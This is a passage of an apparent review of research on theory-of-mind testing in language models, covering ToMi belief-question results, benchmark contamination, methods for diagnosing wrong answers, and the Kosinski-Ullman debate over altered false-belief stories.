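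An average over first-order questions can still hide a preference for one location, so it helps to separate true beliefs from false ones. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, did this with ParaphrasedToMi, a version of ToMi in more varied language. They included reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. All the models were nearly perfect on the fact questions. These are some of the belief scores, in per cent:

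| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4o, answering directly, tended to name the object's real location, as GPT-3 had done when given four examples. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini mostly showed the opposite bias, towards the original location. At high effort, o3-mini got almost every false-belief question right but missed more than 70% of the true-belief questions, which are supposed to be easier. A program that always named the original location would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong.

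In the three rows for o3-mini, greater reasoning effort raised the false-belief score by 37 points and lowered the true-belief score by 37 points, so the model got different questions wrong but its average stayed the same. A researcher who had asked only about false beliefs would have reported a nearly perfect model. More effort did improve o1 somewhat. Its true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort, while its false-belief score hardly changed.

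Hedger and Fabricius found the same pattern in some four- and five-year-olds, and attributed it to a habit of expecting absent characters to be wrong. The reasoning models may have a similar tendency, perhaps because so many stories of this type in their training text involve a mistaken character. Kim and colleagues do not settle on a cause, because the companies have not released the training data.

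The prompt also affects the score. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 answered 64.6% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly when answering directly. Asking it to think step by step lowered the score to 55.3%, but when the prompt also told it to spell out what the character did and did not know, the score rose to 83.5%. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 80.2% with direct answers, about twice its false-belief score on ParaphrasedToMi. The two studies used different samples and prompts, but the gap suggests that part of GPT-4o's success depended on ToMi's usual wording.

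### The models of 2026

Recent studies often report only an overall ToMi score, partly because they test many datasets at once. Qian and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 79.7% with an ordinary prompt and 89.1% when prompted to assume each option in turn and look for contradictions.

These figures include fact questions, which recent models almost always get right. If fact questions made up between a fifth and a third of the test and GPT-5.4 got them all right, its accuracy on belief questions would be about 70–75% with the ordinary prompt and 84–86% with the other. This rough estimate puts GPT-5.4 well above GPT-3 on belief questions, but still some way below its probable score on fact questions.

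Chung and colleagues used lettered options and found no progress on their sample of 254 ToMi questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 70.9% overall, GPT-3.5 72.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59.1%. The difference between the two OpenAI models is too small to mean much on so few questions. The overall scores also include fact questions, so they are a poor guide to how well the models answer belief questions.

Models have done better on other tests. In the study by Steele and colleagues, where Anna knows the real colour of a cup and Ben is wrong about it, the leading models made no mistakes about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Models that had only learned to continue text failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and tended to give the true colour. Models tuned to follow instructions passed at about seven billion parameters and above.

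The original GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so its failure may be due more to that kind of training than to a limit of language models in general. But instruction tuning is not enough by itself, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had it and still scored about 60% on ToMi's belief questions. Success on one kind of story also doesn't guarantee success on another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on the colour questions, but when Steele and colleagues used a moved object, it scored between 57% and 65% and mostly chose its answers by position in the text.

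### Test questions in the training data

ToMi and the code that generates it have been public since 2019, so its stories and answers may be in the training data of any model trained on web text since then. *XToM* (2025) points out that most existing language benchmarks are older than the models they test, and so were probably in the training data too.

SocialIQa's questions are part of a large collection called BIG-Bench, and OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 report that some BIG-Bench data had got into the model's training. Sap and colleagues therefore warned against concluding from GPT-4's 79% on SocialIQa that it was close to human performance. They noted that test questions can leak if companies collect text from the web without filtering out tests, or if they keep what researchers type into their models.

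*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a related problem, "training away", in which a developer trains a model on the material used to evaluate it. Ordinary leaks can make newer models look better than older ones, while training away can make a single model appear to improve over time. Writing new questions does not solve this, because they can also end up in training. The paper recommends testing openly available models, which stay the same after release.

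To check for leaks, researchers commonly ask a model to produce an example from a named test, or give it the first sentence of a test story and see whether it can reproduce the next. *MuSeToM* (2026) applied both checks to BigToM and OpenToM, two newer sets of theory-of-mind stories, and found no sign that models had memorised the sampled stories, though it could not rule out contamination. Because these checks test for memorised text, they would miss a model that had learned how such stories usually go, which is the more serious risk on ToMi. Qian and colleagues wrote a rule-based program, with no language model in it, that answered every ToMi question correctly. They developed it with access to the test questions but not the answers, and they warn that tests like this may overestimate theory of mind.

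Contamination is a better reason to doubt high scores than low ones. If GPT-4 had memorised ToMi's answers, it should have scored far above 59% on the belief questions. Exposure to the standard false-belief story could still lower a model's score by training it to answer as if a character holds a false belief when the character does not.

New stories avoid the problem of memorised answers, at least when they first appear. You et al. (2026) wrote such a set, with questions the model had to answer in its own words so it could not score 50% by guessing. GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of the first-order questions correctly and 62% of the second-order ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5% and 33%. When asked to reason step by step on the half of the stories written as narratives, GPT-6 Sol scored 94% and 58%. These second-order questions are harder than most of ToMi's because each depends on two separate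 events.

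## How to find out why a belief question was answered wrongly

A model that correctly answers where an object is but gets the belief question wrong may have failed to track who was in the room, or it may have tracked this correctly but not used it to answer. Some questions were also faulty, so a wrong answer was not always the model's mistake. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one part of the task at a time.

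| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The story is ambiguous, or the official answer is wrong | Have people answer the question |
| The model lost track of events | Ask fact questions that need more than the first or last location |
| The model did not work out who saw what | Ask who saw each event |
| The model knew who saw what but drew the wrong conclusion | Tell it who saw each event, then ask the belief question |
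| Events the character missed influenced the answer | Delete those events from the story, then ask again |

### Faulty questions

ToMi's generator sometimes gives a belief question the wrong official answer. The character has a false belief, but the official answer is the object's real location. Sap and colleagues removed the cases they had noticed, which cut their evaluation set from 5,994 questions to 5,170. Four of ToMi's six questions per story are about beliefs, so roughly a fifth of the belief questions had a wrong official answer.

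On the uncorrected questions, a program that reasoned perfectly about beliefs would have scored only about 79%, and one that always gave the real location would have scored too high.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates another, subtler problem with ToMi using one story. Oliver and Ethan enter the front yard, and Liam enters the kitchen. A hat is in the basket. Ethan leaves the front yard and goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the hat to a box. Where does Ethan think the hat is?

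The official answer is the basket, because Ethan saw the hat there. But the reader has to infer that the basket is in the front yard, because Oliver is there when he later takes the hat out of the basket. The reader must also assume that nobody changes rooms unless the move is described.

Sclar and colleagues gave this template to 20 people, with different objects filled in. With a hat and a box, 80% of the answers matched the official one, compared with only 20% with an apple and a pantry. People presumably assumed the pantry was in or near the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple. ToMi's official answer is "basket" either way, because the generator picks objects and containers at random, without regard to what people know about them.

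The ambiguity affects belief questions but not fact questions. The apple was first in the basket and is now in the pantry, whichever rooms these are in. Ethan's belief depends on what he could see, which depends on where the containers are. A model that uses everyday knowledge about pantries, as most of these people did, would lose marks only on the belief question, which would widen the fact-belief gap.

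This small check covered only one template, so it can't show how many of ToMi's questions are ambiguous. Better evidence comes from a corrected version of ToMi, in which Sclar and colleagues fixed the wrong answers and added sentences saying where each container is, such as "The basket is in the front yard." The four models that Zhang and colleagues tested on corrected stories in 2025 still had gaps of 29 to 42 percentage points, so faulty questions can't explain most of the gap in those models.

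They probably explain only part of GPT-3's gap too. Sap and colleagues had already removed the wrong answers they noticed, though not the ambiguous stories. Measuring the effect exactly would require testing the same model on both versions of the questions under the same conditions.

### Selecting what the character knows

If a model can read a story but can't work out which parts of it a character knows, giving it that information should correct its answers. Sclar and colleagues tested this with SymbolicToM, an algorithm that keeps a separate record of what each character believes about the world. It needs no training and works with any language model.

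Each record is a graph, a set of items joined by labelled links, such as "celery – is in – basket". One graph holds the true state of the world. The others hold what each character believes, and what each character thinks every other character believes. The algorithm goes through the story one sentence at a time:

1. **Add the result.** A language model states what is true after the sentence, for example "The celery is in the box." Another program turns this into a new link in the graph of the real world.
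2. **Find the witnesses.** Every character connected to the new link counts as a witness. In practice, this means everyone in the same room.
3. **Delete what is out of date.** A model trained to spot contradictions finds the old links that are no longer true, such as the one between the celery and the basket. The algorithm deletes them only after it has found the witnesses, because a character who walks out still witnesses their own departure.
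4. **Update the witnesses' graphs.** Characters who did not witness the event keep their old graphs. A character who enters a room also learns what is visible there.

Second-order beliefs follow the same principle. If *W* is the set of witnesses to a sentence, the algorithm updates its record of what *p*₁ thinks *p*₂ believes only when both of them are witnesses:

$$\text{update } B_{p_1,p_2} \quad\text{only if}\quad p_1 \in W \ \text{ and } \ p_2 \in W.$$

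In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob are in a room with a basket and a box. The table shows where the celery is in each graph after each sentence.

| Sentence | Witnesses | Real world | Bob's belief | Alice's belief | What Bob thinks Alice believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the celery in the basket. | Alice, Bob | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Alice leaves the room. | Alice, Bob | basket | basket | basket | basket |
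| Bob moves the celery to the box. | Bob | box | box | basket | basket |

Suppose the question is "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery when she returns?" The algorithm takes the graph in the last column and retrieves the sentences its links came from, which don't include the sentence about the box. It then gives the language model this shortened story with a simpler question, "Where is the celery?" The only place left to name is the basket, which is the right answer.

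When Sclar and colleagues gave ChatGPT the whole story and asked the original question, it answered that Bob would expect Alice to look in the box, since he had moved the celery there.

They then tested GPT-3 Davinci on 100 ToMi questions of each type, with and without the algorithm. They used a later version of Davinci, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and gave it no solved examples. These are its scores in per cent:

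| Question | Davinci alone | Davinci with SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98 | 98 |
| Reality | 86 | 77 |
| First-order, true belief | 75 | 96 |
| First-order, false belief | 25 | 96 |
| Second-order, true belief | 14 | 93 |
| Second-order, false belief | 26 | 90 |
| Average | 54 | 92 |

The average rose by 38 points, entirely because of the belief questions. Davinci could find an object in the sentences, but it had failed to select the sentences that the character knew about. Most of its errors disappeared once the algorithm selected them.

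The algorithm did the reasoning about beliefs, using rules its designers had written, so the gain doesn't show that Davinci had a hidden ability to do it. Grant and colleagues had similarly given their network a separate memory for each character. One of the algorithm's rules is that everyone in a place sees everything that happens there. Sclar and colleagues point out that this rule would fail for a sentence like "Anne is in the USA."

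SymbolicToM also both shortens the story and removes the character from the question. The new wording can matter a good deal by itself. On two sets of more complicated stories, GPT-3.5 scored 1% and 0% alone and 100% with SymbolicToM. Its low scores came from refusals, such as replying that the text didn't give enough information to tell where Bob thinks Alice will search. A plain question about the celery gives the model no reason to refuse, so the gain is weak evidence about how well the model tracks beliefs.

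### Who saw what, and what follows from it

To answer a belief question, a reader has to work out what the character saw and then what the character must think as a result. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested these two steps separately on eight models, using 600 questions from the corrected version of ToMi, half about true beliefs and half about false ones.

In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard. Lucas leaves for the porch, and Ella then moves the boots to the pantry. To test perception, the researchers had the model list who perceived the event in each sentence. To test the step from perception to belief, they gave it the correct list, which named only Ella as perceiving the move, and asked where Lucas would look for the boots.

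They also tried deleting every sentence that Lucas had not perceived. This resembles SymbolicToM, except that the question is still where Lucas will look. The table shows the results on false-belief stories for the five models given all the tests. The first column of figures is the percentage of sentences for which the model named the right perceivers, and the others are the percentage of belief questions it answered correctly.

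| Model | Naming who perceived each event | Story alone | Story with correct list of perceivers | Unperceived sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |

Most of the models could identify who perceived what. If failing to do this had caused their errors, giving them a correct list of who perceived what should have helped a lot, but only Claude 3 Sonnet gained more than a point. Deleting the sentences about what the character had not perceived brought every model to at least 97%.

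Jung and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble ignoring irrelevant information. They compare ignoring it to inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a prominent but wrong response. Bloom and German raised the same difficulty about three-year-olds.

These figures can mislead, because a story has about a dozen sentences and a model can name the perceivers correctly for over 90% of them but still get the move wrong, which is the only one that matters. Jung and colleagues partly dealt with this by using each model's own list of perceivers to decide which sentences to delete. Four of the five models then scored between 91% and 100% on false-belief questions, so they must usually have been right about the move. Llama 3 scored 74%, which suggests that it had some trouble with perception.

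The format of the list may also have caused errors. Llama 3's score fell from 80% to 32% when it received the correct list, which should have made the question easier. The researchers wrote the list in JSON, a format for computer data, with names attached to every sentence. A low score in that column may therefore reflect difficulty reading the format as well as difficulty inferring belief from perception.

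The scores after deletion are also less impressive than they look, because without the sentence about the pantry, the cupboard is the only container in the story. A model can then answer "cupboard" without using any information about Lucas. Steele and colleagues' one-colour items had the same weakness.

True-belief stories are more revealing here. The character saw the move and so knows about both containers, and the shortened story still mentions both. The models had everything the character knew and little else, but they still often gave the wrong location. GPT-4o scored 66% on these stories, Llama 3 68% and Mixtral 76%.

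The wording of the question may be responsible. With SymbolicToM, which asks where the object is instead of where the character will look, all five models scored at least 99.7% on true-belief questions. GPT-4o scored 34 points higher with SymbolicToM than with the other method. The comparison is imperfect because the methods don't select exactly the same sentences, but Jung and colleagues also suspect that the rephrasing explains the difference. Asking where someone will look may lead these models to expect that the character is mistaken, as it seems to do with later reasoning models.

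### Losing track of the facts

The evidence so far suggests that models follow events well and make mistakes only when they infer beliefs from those events. But ToMi's fact questions are so easy that a model can answer them all correctly and still be unable to follow a complicated series of events.

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that writes harder stories. Characters can move objects between rooms, change them (by salting an apple, for instance) and tell each other things in public or in private. A character may also watch in secret, or miss an event in the same room because they are looking at their phone. The program tracks what each character knows and uses this to produce the questions and answers. A human check of 100 of these answers found 99% agreement, so wrong official answers are not a serious problem here.

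ExploreToM also looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It builds a story a few events at a time and continues the versions with the lowest value of

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s).$$

Here *g*(*s*) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The term *h*(*s*) is lower when the finished story is more likely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a certain number of characters. On the hardest types of story, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%.

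For about half the questions, the answer depended on which character the question was about. The rest had the same answer for every character, because nobody was missing any relevant information, so answering them requires only a correct record of events. The table shows the percentage of each kind answered correctly.

| Model | Answer depends on the character | Every character would agree |
|---|---|---|
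| GPT-4o | 58 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49 | 31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45 | 26 |

All three models did worse on the questions that should have been easier. Sclar and colleagues conclude that language models can't reliably track the state of the world, and that they may need to get better at this before they can have theory of mind. If so, some wrong answers to belief questions come from losing track of what happened, rather than from failing to reason about what someone believes.

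ExploreToM keeps the stories that a model fails, so if a model sometimes loses track of objects, the search will find stories where that happens. The scores therefore show that such failures exist but don't measure how common they are in ordinary stories. The questions on which everyone agrees also differ from ToMi's fact questions. Some ask where a character thinks something is, and others ask about a point in the middle of the story, such as where an object was before a certain event.

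A training experiment in the same study suggests that trouble tracking events explains only part of the problem. The researchers trained five copies of a small Llama model on ExploreToM stories and then tested them on ToMi. The copies differed in how many of their training stories included a question whose answer depended on the character, from none to all of them. Every story gave practice at following events, but the copies scored high on ToMi only when a large share of their stories included such a question.

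Such practice may also be rare in ordinary text. When the researchers generated simple stories at random, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters would disagree. They suggest that much of the text language models learn from, such as news articles, also rarely requires them to keep different people's beliefs apart.

A control can help separate the two kinds of failure. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) took false-belief stories and changed only the name in the final sentence, so that it was about the character who had moved the object. That character always knows where the object is. The sentence has the same form, but a model can complete it just by following the plot. A model that fails this version is struggling with something more basic than false beliefs, such as following the plot.

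Another approach is to read through a system's mistakes. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) did this for PDDL-MIND, which turns a story into a symbolic record of events before answering. Of 40 wrong answers, 13 came from a wrong or incomplete record. In the other 27, the record was right but the system drew the wrong conclusion about a belief or about what would have happened otherwise. The system answered about 12% of questions wrongly, so even with perfect records it would have got about 8% wrong. These proportions may not hold for an ordinary language model, which has no such record to help it follow events.

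Counts like these are also hard to compare because researchers use the same terms differently. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of reasoning models, uses "state tracking error" for cases where a model updates a character's belief after an event the character did not witness. The PDDL-MIND study could count the same mistake as a failure to reason about beliefs, provided that the record of events was correct.

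### Beliefs that change over time

A false-belief question requires a model to recall an earlier situation, since Sally's belief about the marble was true when she left the room. Models might therefore get some of these questions wrong because they have trouble recovering information that has since been replaced. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* examined this in conversations where a character changes their mind.

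In an example from the study, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day booking is possible. The manager, Ben, knows that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this partway through the conversation. One question asks what Alex believed before learning it, and another asks what Alex believes afterwards. Each question has four answer options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time on average.

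The six models averaged 63.9% on the later belief but only 27.7% on the earlier one. Llama 3.3 70B did best on both, with 71.3% and 40.9%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.9% on later beliefs and 12.1% on earlier ones. Because 12.1% is well below chance, the model was probably not guessing. It may have been choosing the later belief, which is one of the wrong options in the study's example.

Both questions are about the same person's beliefs, so a general inability to attribute beliefs can't explain the difference. The study attributes the difference to recency bias and to interference, in which new information makes older information harder to retrieve. Both also affect human memory.

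This could also explain why some models name the marble's current location when asked where Sally will look. It can't explain every failure, though, because OpenAI's reasoning models more often made the opposite mistake in the tests by Kim and colleagues and named the original location. The six models in the conversation study were fairly small or old, and language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions. The study did not test people, so it is unclear how hard the questions about earlier beliefs are for a careful reader.

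### Listing what every character believes

All these methods work back from the answer to a question. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to write out the facts of a story and the relevant beliefs of every character. They used 895 short stories from an existing test, including stories about false beliefs, hints, social blunders and attempts at persuasion.

They compared each model's list with a reference list using the F1 score. This combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's statements that match the reference, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference statements that the model found:

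$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model can't get a high score by listing every belief it can think of, because that would lower its precision. The table shows the scores of four of the nine models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Facts of the story | Beliefs about the world | Beliefs about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
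| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

All nine models did better on facts than on first-order beliefs. The gap was about 26 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall score. The fact-belief gap therefore also appears when a model has no options to choose from and no particular question to answer. For most models, second-order and higher beliefs were no harder than first-order ones, so the main drop came between facts and first-order beliefs.

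In a second task, the researchers gave models the reference statements and had them label each one in seven ways. One label was for whether the information was private to one character, shared by some or known to everyone. The ten models in this task scored between 56% and 75% on that label, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 50%. They were much better at recognising whether a statement was a fact, a belief or a belief about a belief, with most scoring over 90%.

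The gap in the first task may be partly due to how the researchers scored it. A character in a story has many beliefs, most of them too obvious to mention, so two careful readers could easily list different ones, though they would be more likely to agree on the events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 decided which statements matched. GPT-5 agreed with human judges 88% of the time. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a Llama model, though the models' ranking stayed much the same.

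The lists also revealed mistakes that ordinary questions did not reveal. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. Conversely, Gemma 3 27B ranked second of the nine models at listing facts and beliefs but last at answering questions about the same stories.

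## How to check a correct answer by changing the story slightly

A correct answer to a belief question can come from reasoning about the character, or from knowing how such stories usually go. To tell which, researchers change a detail that alters what the character believes and check whether the model's answer changes too. In 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University proposed that language models may have developed theory of mind without anyone building it in, and much of this work grew out of the dispute over that claim.

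### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. Critics objected that every story involved a false belief. Kosinski then reworded the tasks and added true-belief stories in the revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023, published in 2024).

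Half of the tasks are Sally-Anne tasks. The other half are "unexpected contents" tasks, which psychologists devised for children in 1987. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence that tests a fact, what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn), and another that tests her belief, in which she tells a friend what she has found (a bag of chocolate).

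Each task also has three true-belief controls, which are slightly changed versions of the story in which the character is not mistaken. Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which made eight stories, each with two sentences for the model to complete. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly. A model guessing between two answers would do this once in 65,536 attempts on average.

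| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models | 0% |
| GPT-3 Davinci, January 2022 version | 5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci, November 2022 version | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 20% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 75% |

GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the others. Kosinski compares its overall score with that of six-year-olds in earlier studies, but those children answered ordinary false-belief questions rather than sets of 16. Many of the five-year-olds that Hedger and Fabricius describe failed true-belief stories, so six-year-olds might do worse on Kosinski's full tasks, which include such stories.

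As with joint accuracy on ToMi, a few mistakes lower the score a lot. If a model's mistakes were independent, a model that completed 90% of the sentences correctly would solve only about 19% of the tasks, and it would have to complete about 98% correctly to solve 75% of the tasks.

### What true-belief controls catch

In another of Kosinski's tasks, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes back and wants to play with the cat. The table shows where John will look according to each of four simple rules, in this story and its three controls. Wrong answers are in bold.

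| Rule | John is away during the move | John watches the move and leaves later | John is away, but Mark phones to tell him | Mark plays with the cat but puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | basket | box | box | basket |
| Name the cat's real location | **box** | box | box | basket |
| Name the first location | basket | **basket** | **basket** | basket |
| Assume that anyone who has left is wrong | basket | **basket** | **basket** | **box** |
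| Name the cat's location when John left | basket | box | **basket** | basket |

A model that assumes a false belief whenever someone leaves the room will get every false-belief story right, but it will fail all three controls, because John leaves in each of them and still knows where the cat is. The last rule in the table fails only when Mark phones, so a test with just one kind of control could miss it.

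Every rule in the table scores zero under Kosinski's scoring, but that score does not show which stories a model failed. To show that, researchers have to report the false-belief and true-belief scores separately, as Kim and colleagues did for ParaphrasedToMi.

Kosinski's scores from before and after he added controls provide a partial check of this kind. The November 2022 version of Davinci solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after he reworded them, and 20% once the controls counted. It therefore failed at least one control in two thirds of the reworded tasks it would otherwise have solved. GPT-4 fell much less, from 95% to 75% after both changes.

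Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) give an example of such a failure in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move. It answered correctly when Natalie left the room, supposedly the harder story.

### Theory of mind as a by-product

Kosinski explains the rising scores by arguing that theory of mind helps a program predict text. Human writing is full of people who believe different things, and a model can better predict what they will say and do if it keeps track of those beliefs. In remarks reported by PsyPost (2025), he argues that a program also has to model reasoning, personality and emotion, because they shape the words it is predicting.

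Two of Kosinski's results fit this explanation. Scores rose as the models' language skills improved, and models that did well on one type of task also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 models. Kosinski takes the correlation as a sign of a single ability behind both. But most of the models solved almost no tasks of either type, so the correlation depends on the few that did well, and general skill with language could also explain it.

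Shapira and colleagues object that nobody can test a claim of spontaneous emergence without seeing the training data, which may have included similar tests. Kosinski replies that some exposure to such stories is part of his argument, since children also seem to learn about minds from stories and situations in which people believe different things. He adds that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorised answer to the controls and the swapped versions.

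Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argue that the sudden jump in scores makes it likely that developers trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks. They suggest that a model trained this way would still attribute a false belief to the character when the container is transparent. However, a model could also learn to do this from reading many copies of the Sally-Anne story.

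GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained to follow instructions, so we can't tell from their scores what learning to predict text achieves by itself. Models without that training failed Steele and colleagues' colour questions.

### Ullman's eight changes

The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already tried the transparent container in February 2023, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He changed the popcorn and cat stories from Kosinski's first version in four ways each. GPT-3.5 had answered the original stories correctly, with a probability of 98–99%. Each change made that answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave it a higher probability than the right one.

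| Change to the story | Old answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the false label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The containers for the cat are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% |
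| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

The last change is particularly telling because answering correctly requires no knowledge of glass or labels. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should think it is there, but GPT-3.5 gave the answer that would have been right for John.

The model's answers also depended on details that had nothing to do with the story. When the bag was transparent and the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn, at 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported chocolate as the more probable answer, apparently because of an extra space before one sentence in the prompt.

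Some of the altered stories are less clear than they look. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to expect either popcorn or chocolate. The cat stories all keep a sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. In the story with transparent containers, a reader could take this to mean that he still doesn't know the cat has moved.

### Do failures outweigh successes?

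Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 but can't do 213 × 261. Calling it 99% successful at multiplication would be misleading, since it has probably memorised the easy answers. Similarly, he argues, a model that passes only the familiar version of a false-belief story has probably not learned to reason about beliefs.

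Kosinski answers that Ullman chose only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails, let alone that it never succeeds for the right reason. This is a fair point about frequency, but Ullman's argument doesn't depend on it. He offers another explanation for the successes, that the model has learned the usual pattern of the story.

A more serious difficulty is that people also make mistakes on the altered stories. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found that people and models were both nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. When they tested GPT models and 757 people on stories altered in the ways Ullman had used, the models did badly, as before, but the people also failed on half of the changes.

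If any failure on a simple variant outweighed success on the standard test, these people would have no theory of mind either. Ullman's argument therefore works only if someone who can reason about beliefs would not make the same mistake. He assumed this about all of his changes, but it appears to be false for half of them. The other half are still evidence against the models. The direction of the errors is also evidence against them, because GPT-3.5 gave the answer that fits the original story rather than answering at random.

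Ullman could reply that the same mistake means different things in people and machines. He argues that psychologists may accept the test for children while doubting a machine that passes it, because children learn from far less language and are probably built differently. This position is consistent, but it depends on prior beliefs about language models as well as on the models' answers to these stories.

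### Six tests and a larger set of variants

Ullman's paper had only eight altered stories, so Shapira and colleagues wrote a larger set and tested 15 models on it and five other tests. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. Besides ToMi and SocialIQa, they used:

- **TriangleCOPA**, questions about the behaviour of triangles and a circle that act like people;
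- **Epistemic Reasoning**, questions about what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen";
- **FauxPas-EAI**, stories in which someone may say something tactless without realising it;
- **Adv-CSFB**, their new set of 183 questions, based on Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column is the score for always giving a test's most common answer.

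| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleCOPA | 84 | 94 | 52 |
| SocialIQa | 67 | 79 | 36 |
| ToMi | 70 | 70 | 56 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 45 | 43 | 63 |
| FauxPas-EAI, single questions | 73 | 74 | 55 |
| FauxPas-EAI, whole stories | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| Adv-CSFB, single questions | 70 | 75 | – |
| Adv-CSFB, whole stories | 42 | 57 | – |

GPT-4 was excellent on one test, but on another it did worse than it would have by always giving the same answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models have some theory-of-mind abilities, but not robust ones. Models tended to do better on the older tests, perhaps because they had more opportunity to train on them, or because researchers keep writing harder ones.

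The results on Adv-CSFB are the most relevant to Ullman's argument because they give separate scores for each kind of change. In the stories where someone moves an object, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on ordinary false beliefs. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, it scored 0%. The January 2022 version of Davinci had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes, so GPT-4 did worse on them than this older model, even though newer models improved on the standard story.

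This half of the set had only 73 questions, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above", which counted as wrong. But a score of zero on two kinds of change, compared with 97.5% on the standard story, is hard to explain by chance.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. People rarely write about characters who correctly believe something obvious, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprise. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a question as relevant, including a label that the character can't read. A person might do the same, since storytellers don't usually mention a label for no reason.

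### What the models miss about a transparent container

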